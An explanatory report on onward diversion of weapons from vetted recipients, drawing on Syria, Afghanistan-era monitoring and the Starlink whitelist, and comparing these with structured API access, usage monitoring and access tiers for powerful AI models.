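# Vetting recipients and tiering access to stop dangerous AI capabilities being passed on

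## What onward diversion is and where it can be stopped

In 2019 Bulgaria shipped 81 mm mortar rounds to the armed forces of the United Arab Emirates. Five years later a militia in Darfur seized rounds with the same serial number from a supply convoy of the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, according to Reuters' *UN panel investigates Emirati links to seized weapons in Darfur* (2025).

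Bulgaria's foreign ministry told Reuters that nobody had asked its permission to re-export the rounds, and the Emirates deny arming the Rapid Support Forces. When Reuters reported the case, it was not clear who had moved the rounds, but they had ended up with someone other than the recipient Bulgaria approved. This is onward diversion, in which a weapon or tool passes from its approved recipient to someone the supplier did not approve, by sale, gift, theft, capture or defection.

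Suppliers usually try to prevent diversion by vetting recipients, which means checking who they are and what they are likely to do before transferring anything or granting access. But a recipient's circumstances can change after the check. An army can lose a depot to its enemy, a company can hire contractors or be sold, and a rebel group can split or merge, leaving its arms with a successor group that nobody has vetted. AI developers face the same problem when they give only vetted organisations access to a powerful model, because each organisation has its own staff and contractors. Arms exporters and AI companies both need to know how much initial vetting can achieve and what must follow it.

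Onward diversion is diversion that happens after an approved recipient has taken delivery. Diversion itself is a broader term, and specialists define it slightly differently. Marsh (2019), in *Preventing Diversion*, defines it as movement from authorised to unauthorised possession or use, so a weapon can count as diverted without leaving its owner. Malaret Baldo, Martinez Miralles and colleagues (2023), in *Diversion Analysis Framework*, classified more than 200 documented cases, including some in which goods were diverted before they arrived. They also list ways that weapons already in service are diverted, including desertion, surrender and rental.

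### When a supplier can act

The main international rule on diversion is Article 11 of the United Nations' *Arms Trade Treaty* (2013). It obliges every member state involved in a transfer of conventional arms, from battle tanks to rifles, to take measures to prevent diversion. Most of the measures it names for exporters come before the goods leave: assessing the risk, examining the parties to the deal, asking for certificates and assurances, and refusing the export if necessary. The treaty does not define diversion, as Malaret Baldo and colleagues point out, and not every state has joined. It had 118 member states in August 2026, including Bulgaria, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Final Report* (2026). The United Arab Emirates has signed but not ratified it, and the United States, also a signatory, gave notice in 2019 that it does not intend to join.

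At the moment of transfer, suppliers rely on vetting and on the end-use certificate, a signed promise by the buyer that names the final user. The buyer usually also promises not to pass the goods to another party (retransfer) without the supplier's consent. The Arms Trade Treaty's *Possible Measures to Prevent and Address Diversion* (2018), a list of voluntary options compiled by a working group of treaty members, includes authenticating each certificate through diplomatic channels and confirming that the named user is genuine. Malaret Baldo and colleagues recount a case from around 2000 in which Nicaragua skipped these checks. Two arms dealers posing as brokers for the Panamanian police presented a fake purchase order and a fake certificate. The ship carrying 3,000 rifles and 2.5 million rounds went to Colombia instead of Panama and unloaded them for a paramilitary group. This was a failure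 of vetting rather than onward diversion, because no approved recipient ever had the rifles. A call to the Panamanian police would probably have exposed the fraud.

Even when a certificate is genuine, the signatory can break the promise. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the Islamic State* (2017), based on more than 40,000 items its investigators documented in Iraq and Syria, found that retransfer in breach of such agreements was a significant source of the group's arms. One anti-tank weapon went from a European factory to Islamic State within two months.

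In end-use monitoring, the supplier checks after delivery that the goods are still with the approved user. The working group's list includes regular site visits, physical inventories and security rules for the recipient's stores, which an exporter can inspect before it ships anything. Tracking technology may also help. The Flemish Peace Institute's *Project D-TECT* assessed 14 technologies, including radio tags and two-dimensional codes, and found promise but also significant barriers to putting them into practice. Marks help only while they stay on the weapon. In Niger in 2013, according to Malaret Baldo and colleagues, a senior security officer chiselled the serial numbers off new assault rifles and sold the rifles to members of Boko Haram.

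The treaty requires much less of exporters at this stage. Under Article 7, an exporter that learns something new after authorising a deal "is encouraged to reassess" it. If a member state detects a diversion, Article 11 requires "appropriate measures" and suggests warning other states, examining the diverted shipment and opening an investigation. These measures are all sensible, but none of them returns the weapons.

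Control at the moment of use means being able to monitor what the recipient does, refuse particular uses, and revoke the recipient's access entirely. Mortar rounds can't be controlled this way, but terminals for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, can be, because the dish is useless without the satellites. Thubron (2026), in *Russian forces thrown into communications chaos after Starlink cutoff*, reports that Russian forces came to depend on thousands of terminals that smugglers bought on the black market in Central Asia, even though US sanctions forbid Starlink's sale to Russia or use by it. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government introduced a whitelist, and terminals in Ukraine that were not on it stopped connecting.

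The measure cut off terminals that no inspector could have recovered. It also cut off some of the wrong people, including a Ukrainian officer who lost communications at two combat positions, according to Kent, Vlasova and colleagues (2026) in *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine have been 'cut off'*. The military effect is harder to judge. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister called it a catastrophe for the enemy, but front-line officers in the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink 'catastrophe' for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* disagreed about whether Russian assaults had slowed, and one drone operator expected to gain only a few weeks. According to Thubron, Russian forces also began advertising for civilians inside Ukraine who would register terminals in their own names. Revocation worked, but the supplier then had to return to vetting,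 this time of the people applying for the whitelist.

### Objects, files and services

A vetted customer can betray a supplier by passing on a rifle, a computer file or access to an online account, and the damage depends on which of these the customer holds.

Someone who passes on a physical object no longer has it. If an approved army unit sells ten rifles, only ten rifles are diverted, and an inspector with an inventory can discover that they are missing. Some objects, such as ammunition, also get used up and have to be replaced. Conflict Armament Research found that less than 2% of Islamic State's weapons had been made since 2010, compared with more than 15% of its ammunition. Cutting off the supply of something the recipient keeps using up is about as close as an arms exporter can get to revoking access.

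Copying a file is nearly free and leaves the original in place, so an inspector finds nothing missing. In AI, the file that matters contains the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by removing its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block dangerous requests. A single careless recipient can make a copy available to everyone, and the supplier cannot then recall it.

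API access provides a model as a service. Customers use the model over the internet but never hold its weights, which stay on servers that the developer or its cloud partner controls. A dishonest customer can pass on a password or access key, but the developer can cancel either.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, made the case for handling AI models this way when most discussion was about what developers should publish. The argument starts from the fact that a model is both information and a tool. Withholding part of the information works badly for anything with both good and harmful uses, because no amount of information enables only the good ones. Microsoft researchers had tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output was often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code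 online and had full use of it. Shevlane adds that the giver cannot take shared information back and the receiver can easily pass it on.

Shevlane proposed instead that developers let people use a model without giving them the information behind it. The developer sets rules on who may use the model and for what, and prevents users from modifying or reproducing it so that they can't escape the rules. Shevlane used the example of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had put behind an API in 2020. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. Hosting the model let the developer enforce its rules by examining requests for signs of misuse, now usually called usage monitoring, and blocking offenders. The developer could also offer access tiers, which are levels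 of permission with their own entry checks and allowed uses, and change the rules or tiers later. Shevlane also considered partial controls, such as licence keys that expire or weights that work only with a secret key, but thought them less secure than hosting. As with the Starlink terminal, the recipient holds the product but still needs something from the supplier to make it work.

Users of a hosted model receive only its answers, but they can keep any dangerous advice after their accounts are closed. With enough answers, they can also train another model to imitate the first (distillation), which Shevlane proposed limiting with quotas.

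Shevlane raises the objection that controlling access this way concentrates power in whoever runs the servers. One reply is that handing out the technology gives people freedom to use it but no say over how others use it. Another is that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead of companies, but this seems a weaker reply after what happened to Ukraine in October 2026. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones with approved terminals began losing their connection above 160 kilometres per hour, then the next day above 60 to 80, before the limit rose again. Western media, citing unnamed sources, attributed the restrictions to the Trump administration, which was in a dispute with Ukraine's president. The controls that let a supplier cut off thieves also let it cut off allies, and a government that sets the terms of access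 may want to do so.

### What one lapse costs

The chance of at least one leak rises quickly with the number of recipients, even if each one is unlikely to leak. Suppose, hypothetically, that every recipient has passed vetting but still has a 2% chance of leaking each year, independently of the others. The chance that none of 50 recipients leaks in a year is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one leak is about 64%. With 200 recipients, that chance is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%, and the supplier should expect an average of 200 × 0.02 = 4 leaks a year.

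How much a supplier loses when 4 of its 200 recipients leak depends on what it supplies. If it supplies rifles in equal shares, and each leaking recipient loses its whole share, 2% of the stock is gone. If it supplies copies of a file, the first leak can release everything and the other three hardly matter. If it gives each recipient a hosted account, and cuts off each leaking account after 30 days, outsiders get 4 × 30 = 120 account-days of use, or about 0.16% of the 200 × 365 = 73,000 account-days it provides in a year.

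The table adds two variations, still with 200 recipients. In one, better vetting halves the chance of a leak. In the other, the original rate applies for five years, and the supplier replaces each hosted customer it cuts off.

| Thing supplied | 2% chance, one year | 1% chance, one year | 2% chance, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles: expected share of the stock lost | 2% | 1% | 9.6% |
| File: chance that a copy is out | 98% | 87% | practically 100% |
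| Hosted accounts: share of account-days in the wrong hands | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

Halving the leak rate halves the loss of rifles and of account-days, which makes better vetting worthwhile, but it only slightly reduces the chance that the file is released. To bring that chance below 10% a year with 200 recipients, the supplier would need each recipient's yearly probability of leaking to be about 0.05%, or roughly one leak in 1,900 years. Alternatively, the supplier could keep the 2% leak rate and have only five recipients.

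Real rates are hard to find, so it is difficult to check whether 2% is reasonable. The Small Arms Survey's *Arsenals Adrift* (2008) estimated that thieves may take as many as 1 in every 1,000 weapons from civilian owners. That rate is much lower, but it counts weapons rather than recipients, and it covers civilian owners rather than armies in a civil war. The 2% figure is best used to compare the three cases, not to forecast any of them.

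The good result for hosted accounts depends almost entirely on the supplier noticing each leak within 30 days. If it took a year, four leaks would give outsiders 1,460 account-days, or 2%, the same share as for the rifles. Starlink suggests that slow detection is a realistic worry. In February 2024, according to Thubron, Ukrainian military intelligence first accused Russian forces of using the terminals, two years before the whitelist.

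The weakest assumption is independence. Recipients share vendors, and they can collapse together. Suppose that the 200 recipients rely on ten contractors, twenty recipients to each, and that leaks happen only when a contractor fails, with a 2% chance per year. The expected number of leaks is still four. But the chance of any leak in a given year drops to about 18%, and when one comes, it takes in at least twenty recipients at once. For rifles this means many quiet years and then the loss of a tenth of the stock or more. For a file, oddly, it is an improvement, since the supplier only cares about the first leak and the first leak is now less likely. (Shared contractors would normally add to the recipients' own risks, so nobody should take comfort from this.)

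The arms record suggests that diversion happens in bunches. Islamic State captured large quantities of weapons from Iraqi forces when they collapsed in 2014. No yearly rate of diversion per recipient would have predicted that. Almost half the weapons that Conflict Armament Research documented in the group's hands (845) had serial numbers close to those of other identical weapons in the sample. They fell into 240 sets, each from the same production run and probably exported in the same or successive batches. The serial numbers do not prove that the weapons leaked together, since two rifles from one batch can go missing on different occasions, but one would not expect this pattern from thousands of unrelated thefts.

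The calculation also treats every leak as equally bad. It counts a stolen rifle that reaches a poacher the same as a guided anti-tank missile that reaches an army's enemy. Someone who buys a leaked password to a hosted account may only want a cheaper subscription, and thirty days of that use mainly harms the developer's revenue. But someone who needs the answer to one dangerous question may get it on the first afternoon.

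## Vetted rebels in Syria, 2014 to 2018

Vetting recipients was hard in Syria's civil war, which grew out of a 2011 uprising against President Bashar al-Assad. Within a few years, hundreds of armed groups were fighting Assad's army and often one another, and they constantly merged, split and renamed themselves. The United States wanted to arm some of them without arming Islamic State or the Nusra Front, then al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, whose fighters sometimes held the next village.

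### Whom the United States approved

In 2014 Congress authorised the president to openly train and arm vetted Syrian rebels for the first time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Train and Equip Program for Syria* (2015). The defence authorisation act for 2015 required officials, at a minimum, to assess groups and individuals for associations with terrorist organisations, Shia militias that supported Assad, and groups linked to Iran. The act named Islamic State, the Nusra Front, the hardline Islamist group Ahrar al-Sham and Hezbollah as examples. Recipients also had to commit to human rights, the rule of law and "a peaceful and democratic Syria".

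Half of this test covers the recipient's past connections, and the other half requires a promise, much as an end-use certificate does. The test doesn't cover whether the group can defend its own depot or will still exist in a year, which mattered more in Syria.

Congress also limited what the rebels could be trained for. It authorised training to defend Syrians against Islamic State and to secure opposition-held territory, but rejected the Obama administration's request for explicit authority to train rebels to defend civilians against Assad's forces. Many potential recruits had taken up arms to fight Assad. The Congressional Research Service cites press reports that the programme was delayed because the rebels and their regional backers were uncertain about its purpose.

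Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $500 million. The Pentagon planned to field about 3,000 vetted Syrians in 2015 and 5,400 in each of the next two years. By late March 2015, officials had reportedly identified more than 2,000 candidates and vetted 400 of them. The first class began training in early May with 90 people, 3% of the year's target.

In July, 54 graduates entered northern Syria, and within weeks the Nusra Front had abducted their commander and attacked their base. General Lloyd Austin, who led US forces in the region, told a Senate committee that September that only "four or five" were still fighting. The administration suspended the training in October and switched to equipping the leaders of existing groups.

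In Syria, each recipient's chance of leaking depended on the number of recipients, though the calculation of leaks among 200 recipients treats the two as separate. Strict vetting left few recruits, and a force of 54 among thousands of hostile fighters could not protect what it carried. Tighter vetting can therefore leave a supplier with recipients who are more trustworthy but also more likely to lose the weapons.

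The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran a separate, covert programme, later known as Timber Sycamore, which was far larger than the Pentagon's. In September 2013 Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel told senators that the administration was taking steps to arm some rebels under covert authorities. *Secret CIA effort in Syria faces large funding cut* (Miller and DeYoung, 2015), in the Washington Post, reported that the agency had trained and equipped nearly 10,000 fighters and was spending close to $1 billion a year. The programme armed groups to fight Assad, which made recruiting easier. The Trump administration ended it in 2017.

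The CIA never published its vetting standard because the programme was secret, so outsiders can't compare it with the one Congress wrote. It is also hard to know how much diversion either programme's vetting prevented, because rejected groups received nothing, leaving no diverted weapons to find. Vetting presumably did keep the United States from supplying the Nusra Front directly, but keeping weapons away from it after delivery was much harder.

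### Four ways weapons left approved hands

Harakat Hazm lost control of its weapons when it collapsed. About a dozen rebel groups formed this coalition in January 2014, and that spring it became one of the first to receive American TOW anti-tank missiles, which an operator steers to the target. The Nusra Front drove Hazm from positions in Idlib province that autumn and attacked it again west of Aleppo early the next year. In March 2015 Hazm's leaders dissolved the movement. Its remaining fighters joined the Levant Front, an alliance around Aleppo that included hardline factions. Nusra supporters posted photographs of TOW missiles that they said came from a Hazm base. No reliable public count shows how many missiles went to the Levant Front or the Nusra Front.

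The vetting of Hazm revealed little about the Levant Front, a successor group. Fighters who had passed an American check now answered to commanders who had not, so a different organisation gained the use of their weapons without anyone having to sell or steal them.

In September 2015 another group of rebels gave up equipment in return for safe passage. About 70 fighters from the Pentagon's second training class had just crossed into Syria and needed to pass through territory where the Nusra Front was strong. US Central Command first denied reports of a handover, then said the fighters had given a suspected Nusra intermediary six pickup trucks and some ammunition, about a quarter of the equipment the Americans had issued to them. The handover violated the programme's guidelines, as Central Command said, but the fighters may not have had many good options. Even an accurate check on their associations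 might not have predicted what they would do when they needed safe passage.

In June 2016, Islamic State captured rockets and other equipment from the New Syrian Army, a small force that the Pentagon supported from a base at Tanf, in the desert near Jordan and Iraq. Islamic State ambushed the force when it tried to take Al-Bukamal, a town on the Iraqi border. US officials later acknowledged that aircraft supporting the New Syrian Army had left during the battle to strike an Islamic State convoy in Iraq. The New Syrian Army had not betrayed anyone, and its supplier was partly responsible for its losses.

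The fourth route is retransfer by the first buyer, which in this case was the United States. Syrian rebels mostly used Soviet-designed weapons, so the United States bought arms of that type from Bulgaria and Romania. It signed end-use certificates that barred retransfer, then passed the arms on to Syrian groups anyway. Neither exporter would have had much reason to doubt the US Army during vetting, because it was a NATO ally's army with secure depots and ample money. The diversion risk came from the US policy of arming Syrian groups, which did not appear on the certificate.

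The same crate of Romanian rockets could therefore be diverted twice. For the Romanian government, the rockets were diverted when the United States gave them to Syrian rebels. The United States had approved the rebels as recipients, so it saw diversion only when the rockets reached Islamic State. Each government could say that the recipient it supplied had passed its checks.

### What the recovered weapons show

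The best evidence on where these supplies went comes from Conflict Armament Research, whose investigators worked along the front lines against Islamic State from July 2014 to November 2017. They covered an area from Kobane in northern Syria to the south of Baghdad. The Iraqi army and police, the Kurdish Peshmerga in Iraq and a Kurdish militia in Syria gave them access. These forces had recovered the 40,000 or more items in the study from Islamic State. A serial number identifies a single weapon, and a lot number identifies a batch of ammunition from one production run. The investigators sent these numbers to manufacturers and governments and asked who had bought the goods.

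One of the batches was lot 12-14-451, a production run of anti-armour rockets made in Romania and exported to the United States. Investigators later found part of the lot in Mosul, the largest Iraqi city that Islamic State held. The export and the discovery are well documented, but what happened in between is less clear. Conflict Armament Research concluded that the United States had "apparently" supplied such goods to Syrian opposition forces. Investigators cannot tell from a lot number whether those forces sold the rockets, surrendered them or lost them in battle.

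The fastest case in the study was the European anti-tank weapon, which was made in Bulgaria. Within 59 days of export, it went to the United States, then to a party in the Syrian war, then to Islamic State in Iraq, where opposing forces recovered it and an investigator recorded it. An inspector who checked the first recipient's stores once a year would probably have come too late to notice.

The United States and Saudi Arabia had supplied most of the goods that Conflict Armament Research traced to unauthorised retransfer. All of these retransferred goods were of Warsaw Pact calibres, the standard sizes of the former Soviet alliance. But this doesn't mean that the United States and Saudi Arabia supplied most of Islamic State's arms. Russia and China had made more than half of the group's weapons and ammunition. Its stocks in Iraq and Syria also resembled those of the government it was fighting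 in each country, which supports the common view that it first captured many of its arms from the Iraqi and Syrian armies.

The study also cannot establish what share of the arms sent to Syrian rebels ended up with Islamic State. If the United States supplied 10,000 rockets and investigators later found 100 of them in captured Islamic State depots, at least 1% would have been diverted. The true share could be 50%, for example, if the group had already fired most of what it received. To calculate it, investigators would need to know how many rockets the rebels received and how many Islamic State obtained, and they cannot learn either number from the recovered items.

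The sample is also biased because investigators could record only what their hosts had seized and let them see. Stocks that Islamic State hid, used up or moved elsewhere are missing. Someone had also repacked ammunition or painted over and ground off factory marks on a broad range of the items. This makes tracing less likely to succeed, so a study would undercount the suppliers that hid their involvement best.

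Conflict Armament Research nevertheless concluded that foreign supplies to the Syrian war gave Islamic State far more weapons than it could have obtained through battlefield capture alone. The evidence seems stronger for anti-armour rockets than for rifles. More than 60% of the group's weapons were made before 1990, and a rifle of that age could have come from almost anywhere. But nearly 40% of the two main types of anti-armour rocket the group used in Iraq were made between 2014 and 2017. Few of these can have come from the Iraqi depots that fell in the summer of 2014.

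European Union countries had made nearly 20% of those recent rockets, so recent EU-made rockets were a little under 8% (0.4 × 0.2) of all the rockets of these types in the Iraqi sample. Some may have come through buyers other than the United States and Saudi Arabia. The share is modest, but some of the diverted rockets had tandem warheads, whose two charges can defeat modern reactive armour, and Islamic State could endanger the forces fighting it without having thousands of those.

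### Did rationing the missiles work?

Defenders of the CIA programme could reply that the agency controlled its most dangerous weapons more tightly. Rebel commanders said they received only a few TOW missiles at a time and had to film each launch and return the spent tube before receiving more. This gave the agency some control after delivery, although it could not switch off a missile the way SpaceX can switch off a Starlink terminal.

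Rationing limits what an enemy can capture in one attack. Suppose a group fires 100 missiles a year at a steady rate. If the sponsor delivers all of them in January, the group holds about 50 on an average day. If the sponsor delivers ten at a time and replaces each batch once the group has accounted for it, the group holds about five. An enemy that overruns the depot on a random day then captures, on average, a tenth as many missiles, although the annual supply and the vetting are the same.

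The demand for proof also gives commanders a reason not to sell missiles, because a commander who sells one cannot produce its tube and risks losing all future deliveries. The available record is consistent with this having helped. Vetted groups published hundreds of videos of TOW launches, while the Nusra Front and Islamic State showed the missiles only occasionally.

That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the vetted groups had to film their launches and the jihadists did not have to. A group with stolen missiles might even prefer to hide them. The videos show that the intended groups fired many missiles, which is much better evidence than a signed certificate, but they can't show how many missiles went missing.

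The threat of cutting off supplies also fails when a group is collapsing. It works on a commander who expects to ask for more missiles next month, but one whose group is about to dissolve, as Harakat Hazm was in its last days, has little to lose by selling the remaining stock or taking it to a new employer. Fighters can't provide film of a launch or a used tube for a missile they haven't fired, so the system gives the least information about the weapons that a collapsing group leaves behind.

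Proof that a missile was fired also does not show who benefited. In 2015 TOW crews from vetted groups supported offensives in Idlib in which the Nusra Front was a leading force. Even if the crews filmed every launch, returned every tube and kept every missile in approved hands, the Nusra Front still gained territory. It is hard to say whether this was unauthorised use, which Marsh would count as diversion, because the CIA wanted rebels to destroy Assad's tanks and they did so.

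The rationing defence is plausible for TOW missiles and probably explains why no large stock of them turned up in one place. It does not extend to the arms programmes as a whole. Unguided rockets are cheap and supplied by the crate, and no public evidence suggests that the CIA demanded a film and a spent tube for each one. Such rockets made up much of the diverted ammunition that investigators found.

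### Does outside support split rebel groups?

A supplier's money and weapons give fighters a reason to stay in a vetted group. Political scientists have found that such support sometimes holds a group together, depending on who inside the group receives it and who else is offering support.

Idean Salehyan (2010), in *The Delegation of War to Rebel Organizations*, analysed sponsorship as a problem between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it. A government that arms rebels does not have to send its own troops, but it gives up some control over the war. It may choose the wrong rebels, and even well-chosen ones have aims of their own that the sponsor cannot fully observe. Vetting helps the sponsor choose which rebels to support but does little to control how they behave later. For that, the sponsor has to rely on monitoring and the threat of withdrawing support.

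That threat is weaker if the agent has other sponsors. *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse* (Salehyan, David Siroky and Reed Wood, 2014) found that rebels with several state sponsors were more likely to abuse civilians, and argued that no single state could restrain them. The paper studied atrocities, but the same reasoning should apply to lost weapons. Syrian rebels could seek support from Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Turkey and private donors as well as Washington, so a commander who lost one sponsor could often find another.

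Henning Tamm argues in *Rebel Leaders, Internal Rivals, and External Resources* (2016) that foreign support changes the balance of power between a rebel group's leader and the leader's internal rivals. When a sponsor sends everything through the leader, the leader can reward loyal commanders and outbid disloyal ones, and the group tends to stay together. If the sponsor instead strengthens a rival with the same quantity of weapons, a coup or a split becomes more likely.

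Checking every member of a coalition for links to terrorists is less useful if nobody also asks who will control the armoury. Harakat Hazm, a coalition of about a dozen groups, had existed for only a few months when the missiles arrived, so its leaders had had little time to make the member groups depend on them.

*Organizing Insurgency* (Staniland, 2012) gives a reason to be cautious about blaming the sponsor. It compares armed groups in South Asia and finds that the effect of resources depended on the social networks a group grew out of. Leaders with strong existing ties to one another and to local communities could use outside resources to build a disciplined organisation, while groups without such ties often fell apart when given similar resources. On this view, weapons expose a weakness the group already had. Sponsors may also choose groups that are already struggling, so a simple comparison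 of sponsored and unsponsored groups would exaggerate the damage that sponsorship does.

In *Fratricide in Rebel Movements* (2019), Emily Gade, Mohammed Hafez and Michael Gabbay used rebels' own claims on social media to map fighting among 30 groups in Syria. Groups that were far apart in ideology, or very different in size, were more likely to fight each other. Sharing a state sponsor did not seem to reduce the risk. Even two agencies of the US government could not keep their recipients from fighting each other. In early 2016, rebels armed by the CIA fought near Aleppo against the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance backed by the Pentagon.

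Harakat Hazm was young and divided, but the immediate cause of its collapse was an attack by a larger and ideologically distant rival, the kind of conflict that Gade, Hafez and Gabbay found most likely. American support may have made the group a more attractive target, and may also have kept it alive for a few extra months. One collapse is not enough evidence to separate these explanations, but a supplier can still see that it is risky to send guided missiles in spring to a coalition formed in January.

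### Accounting for the Pentagon's equipment

After the first training programme failed, the SDF became the Pentagon's main partner against Islamic State. The Pentagon paid for its equipment, and that of smaller vetted forces, through the Counter-ISIS Train and Equip Fund. Unlike the programme's 2015 graduates, the SDF had thousands of fighters and its own territory, which in principle should have made it easier to supply and check.

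The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Accountability of Counter-Islamic State of Iraq and Syria* (2020) found that the special operations task force in charge had not followed the rules in accounting for the fund's equipment for Syria in the 2017 and 2018 budget years. The task force had no comprehensive list of what it had bought and received, because the units involved kept their records in different places. Congress had authorised $930 million for those two years, of which the Pentagon had budgeted $715.8 million for weapons, ammunition, vehicles and other equipment.

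American personnel at a warehouse in Kuwait kept 4,144 sensitive weapons, such as machine guns and grenade launchers, outdoors in metal shipping containers that did not meet the security standard for those weapons. The unit there did not take inventory consistently, and the auditors concluded that the unit could not determine whether items had been lost or stolen.

The $715.8 million is the equipment budget for two years, not the value of weapons that went missing. The auditors found that the paperwork for that equipment was inadequate, so the Pentagon could not have used it to show that nothing had been diverted. Most or all of the equipment may still have reached the intended units.

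The audit also covered the equipment only up to delivery. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, ownership and accountability passed from the Pentagon to the vetted Syrian forces once they received the equipment. The task force agreed with the findings and by January 2020 had set up a shared electronic archive of records, from purchase orders to final handover papers. This improved the supplier's knowledge of what it had given away, but even a perfect archive of this kind would not show where a machine gun was a year later.

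### The partners join a new army

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the Pentagon's partners had to decide how to deal with the new government. Its president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed in March 2025 to merge their institutions by the end of the year. They still disagreed about the form of the merger and the chain of command at the deadline, according to *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), an account from Syria's state news agency.

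Government forces captured most of the SDF's territory within a few weeks in January 2026, while American troops nearby had orders to stay neutral. A ceasefire on 18 January and a fuller agreement on 29 January set out how the SDF would join the state. In Kurdistan24's *From Battlefields to Brigades*, a deputy defence minister said the army had formally taken in four SDF brigades by May, but the SDF had far more members than those brigades could hold. The minister said some of the SDF's smaller groups could decide whether to join, although no armed formation could remain outside the army.

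Abdi announced the SDF's dissolution on 25 August 2026 at the presidential palace in Damascus, according to Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution* (2026). Unlike Harakat Hazm, the SDF had an agreement on where its fighters would go. But Al Jazeera's *ماذا بقي بحوزة قسد من أسلحة وما مصيرها؟* ("What weapons does the SDF still have, and what will become of them?", 2026) reported in January that none of the merger agreements so far had a clause on weapons. The American supplies it lists include armoured vehicles, rifles, grenade launchers, and TOW and Javelin anti-tank missiles. Government forces had already seized several SDF depots and destroyed a large one near Raqqa.

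The SDF began handing heavy weapons to the army in early September, according to Shafaq News' *Syrian army moves away former SDF tanks*. In November the army was still moving tanks, an artillery gun and truckloads of ammunition out of the northeast. Most of the heavy equipment had belonged to Assad's army before the SDF acquired it. These transfers don't show what happened to the smaller American weapons, which are easier to hide and sell.

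The United States had already failed to account for the weapons of a smaller partner, the New Syrian Army. After its defeat at Al-Bukamal, the group reorganised at Tanf and changed its name twice, eventually becoming the Syrian Free Army. It too joined the government's forces and took its American equipment with it. The US-led task force could not account for that equipment, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026), a quarterly report to Congress for January to March.

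The task force had no legal power to take the equipment back, because the law behind the fund did not provide for confiscation after transfer. The fund also lacked the formal monitoring agreement that accompanies an ordinary American arms sale. The Syrian government had never been a party to the vetting and transfer arrangements with the Syrian Free Army, so it had made no promises about the weapons it now controlled. These gaps existed because the programme's designers had made no provision for a vetted group joining another organisation, not because of a mistake at the initial check.

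IBTimes UK's *Trump Clears Syria for US Military Aid Despite Pentagon Warnings* (2026) points out that this is a failure of accounting, not evidence that anyone stole the equipment or gave it to Islamic State. It is also unclear whether the merger counts as onward diversion. American officials mediated the SDF's agreement with Damascus and welcomed the result, so the United States approved of the new owner in general terms, years after handing over the weapons.

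Al-Sharaa, whose government eventually acquired the weapons, would have failed the original vetting because he once led the Nusra Front, which the 2014 law named as a disqualifying association. He broke publicly with al-Qaeda in 2016 and later led the coalition that helped to overthrow Assad. The US had reasons to change its policy as circumstances changed, and Syria joined the coalition against Islamic State in November 2025. But vetting a recipient for links to the Nusra Front did not protect against the recipient's weapons eventually passing to a government under the group's former leader.

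The same problem now affects any future supply to Syria's army. According to the Lead Inspector General, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency judged that hostile actors had infiltrated the army because vetting was weak and former extremists had been included. Pentagon policy officials thought infiltration by Islamic State in particular was limited, although its extent was unclear. American forces left their last Syrian base in April 2026. The Lead Inspector General's *Operation Inherent Resolve* (2026) for April to June reports that their departure made it harder to identify and vet potential partners.

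In December 2026 the US government published President Trump's decision that Syria was eligible for American military assistance (Dalatey, 2026, *Trump clears Syria to receive US military assistance*). US envoy Tom Barrack said that no assistance would move until negotiations were complete, and that officials would then review each proposal separately. For those reviews, they will need to know who serves in the Syrian units that would receive the weapons. As of the spring, the US could vet Syrian personnel using only the information the Syrian government chose to provide.

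## Checks after delivery in Afghanistan and Ukraine

Unlike the Syrian programme, ordinary American arms transfers to foreign governments come with a monitoring agreement. Congress has required monitoring since 1996, but the checks only have to give "reasonable assurance", as far as is practicable, that recipients are keeping their promises. The Pentagon checks weapons that the US government transfers, and the State Department checks those that American companies sell abroad.

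### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

The Pentagon's programme, Golden Sentry, starts from the transfer agreement, in which the recipient promises to use the weapons only for permitted purposes, keep them secure, and get the State Department's written consent before passing them on or disposing of them. In *Excess Defense Articles* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes two levels of checks after delivery.

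Most weapons get only routine checks. Military staff at the US embassy in each country must observe at least one item, or group of items, every quarter, and they usually do this while visiting a base for another reason. Four observations a year can therefore satisfy the rule, even in a country that holds thousands of American trucks and rifles.

Enhanced checks apply to a short list of sensitive items, such as certain missiles and night-vision devices. Embassy staff first record every item by serial number, normally within 90 days of its arrival. Once a year they inspect the security of the storage sites and count every listed item still in the country. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) cites one official who said he always checked the seals on missile containers, and examined the missile for tampering if a seal was broken.

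When staff find a problem, they are supposed to report it at once to the State Department, which investigates and decides whether to inform Congress. A substantial violation can make the recipient ineligible for further American weapons. This is the main penalty available, since the supplier no longer has the weapon, but GAO found that the State Department was poorly placed to impose it. By February 2025 the Pentagon was tracking 158 possible violations, but the State Department had reported only three violations to Congress since 2019. It had recorded no findings for 43 of the 105 closed cases. One case involved a 2020 report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle, and the official responsible for the case could not remember it.

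The 158 incidents include storage problems and unauthorised modifications, so not all of them were diversions. But a recipient has little reason to fear losing future supplies if nobody decides whether it broke the rules. GAO examined 12 incidents closely and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the investigations were open.

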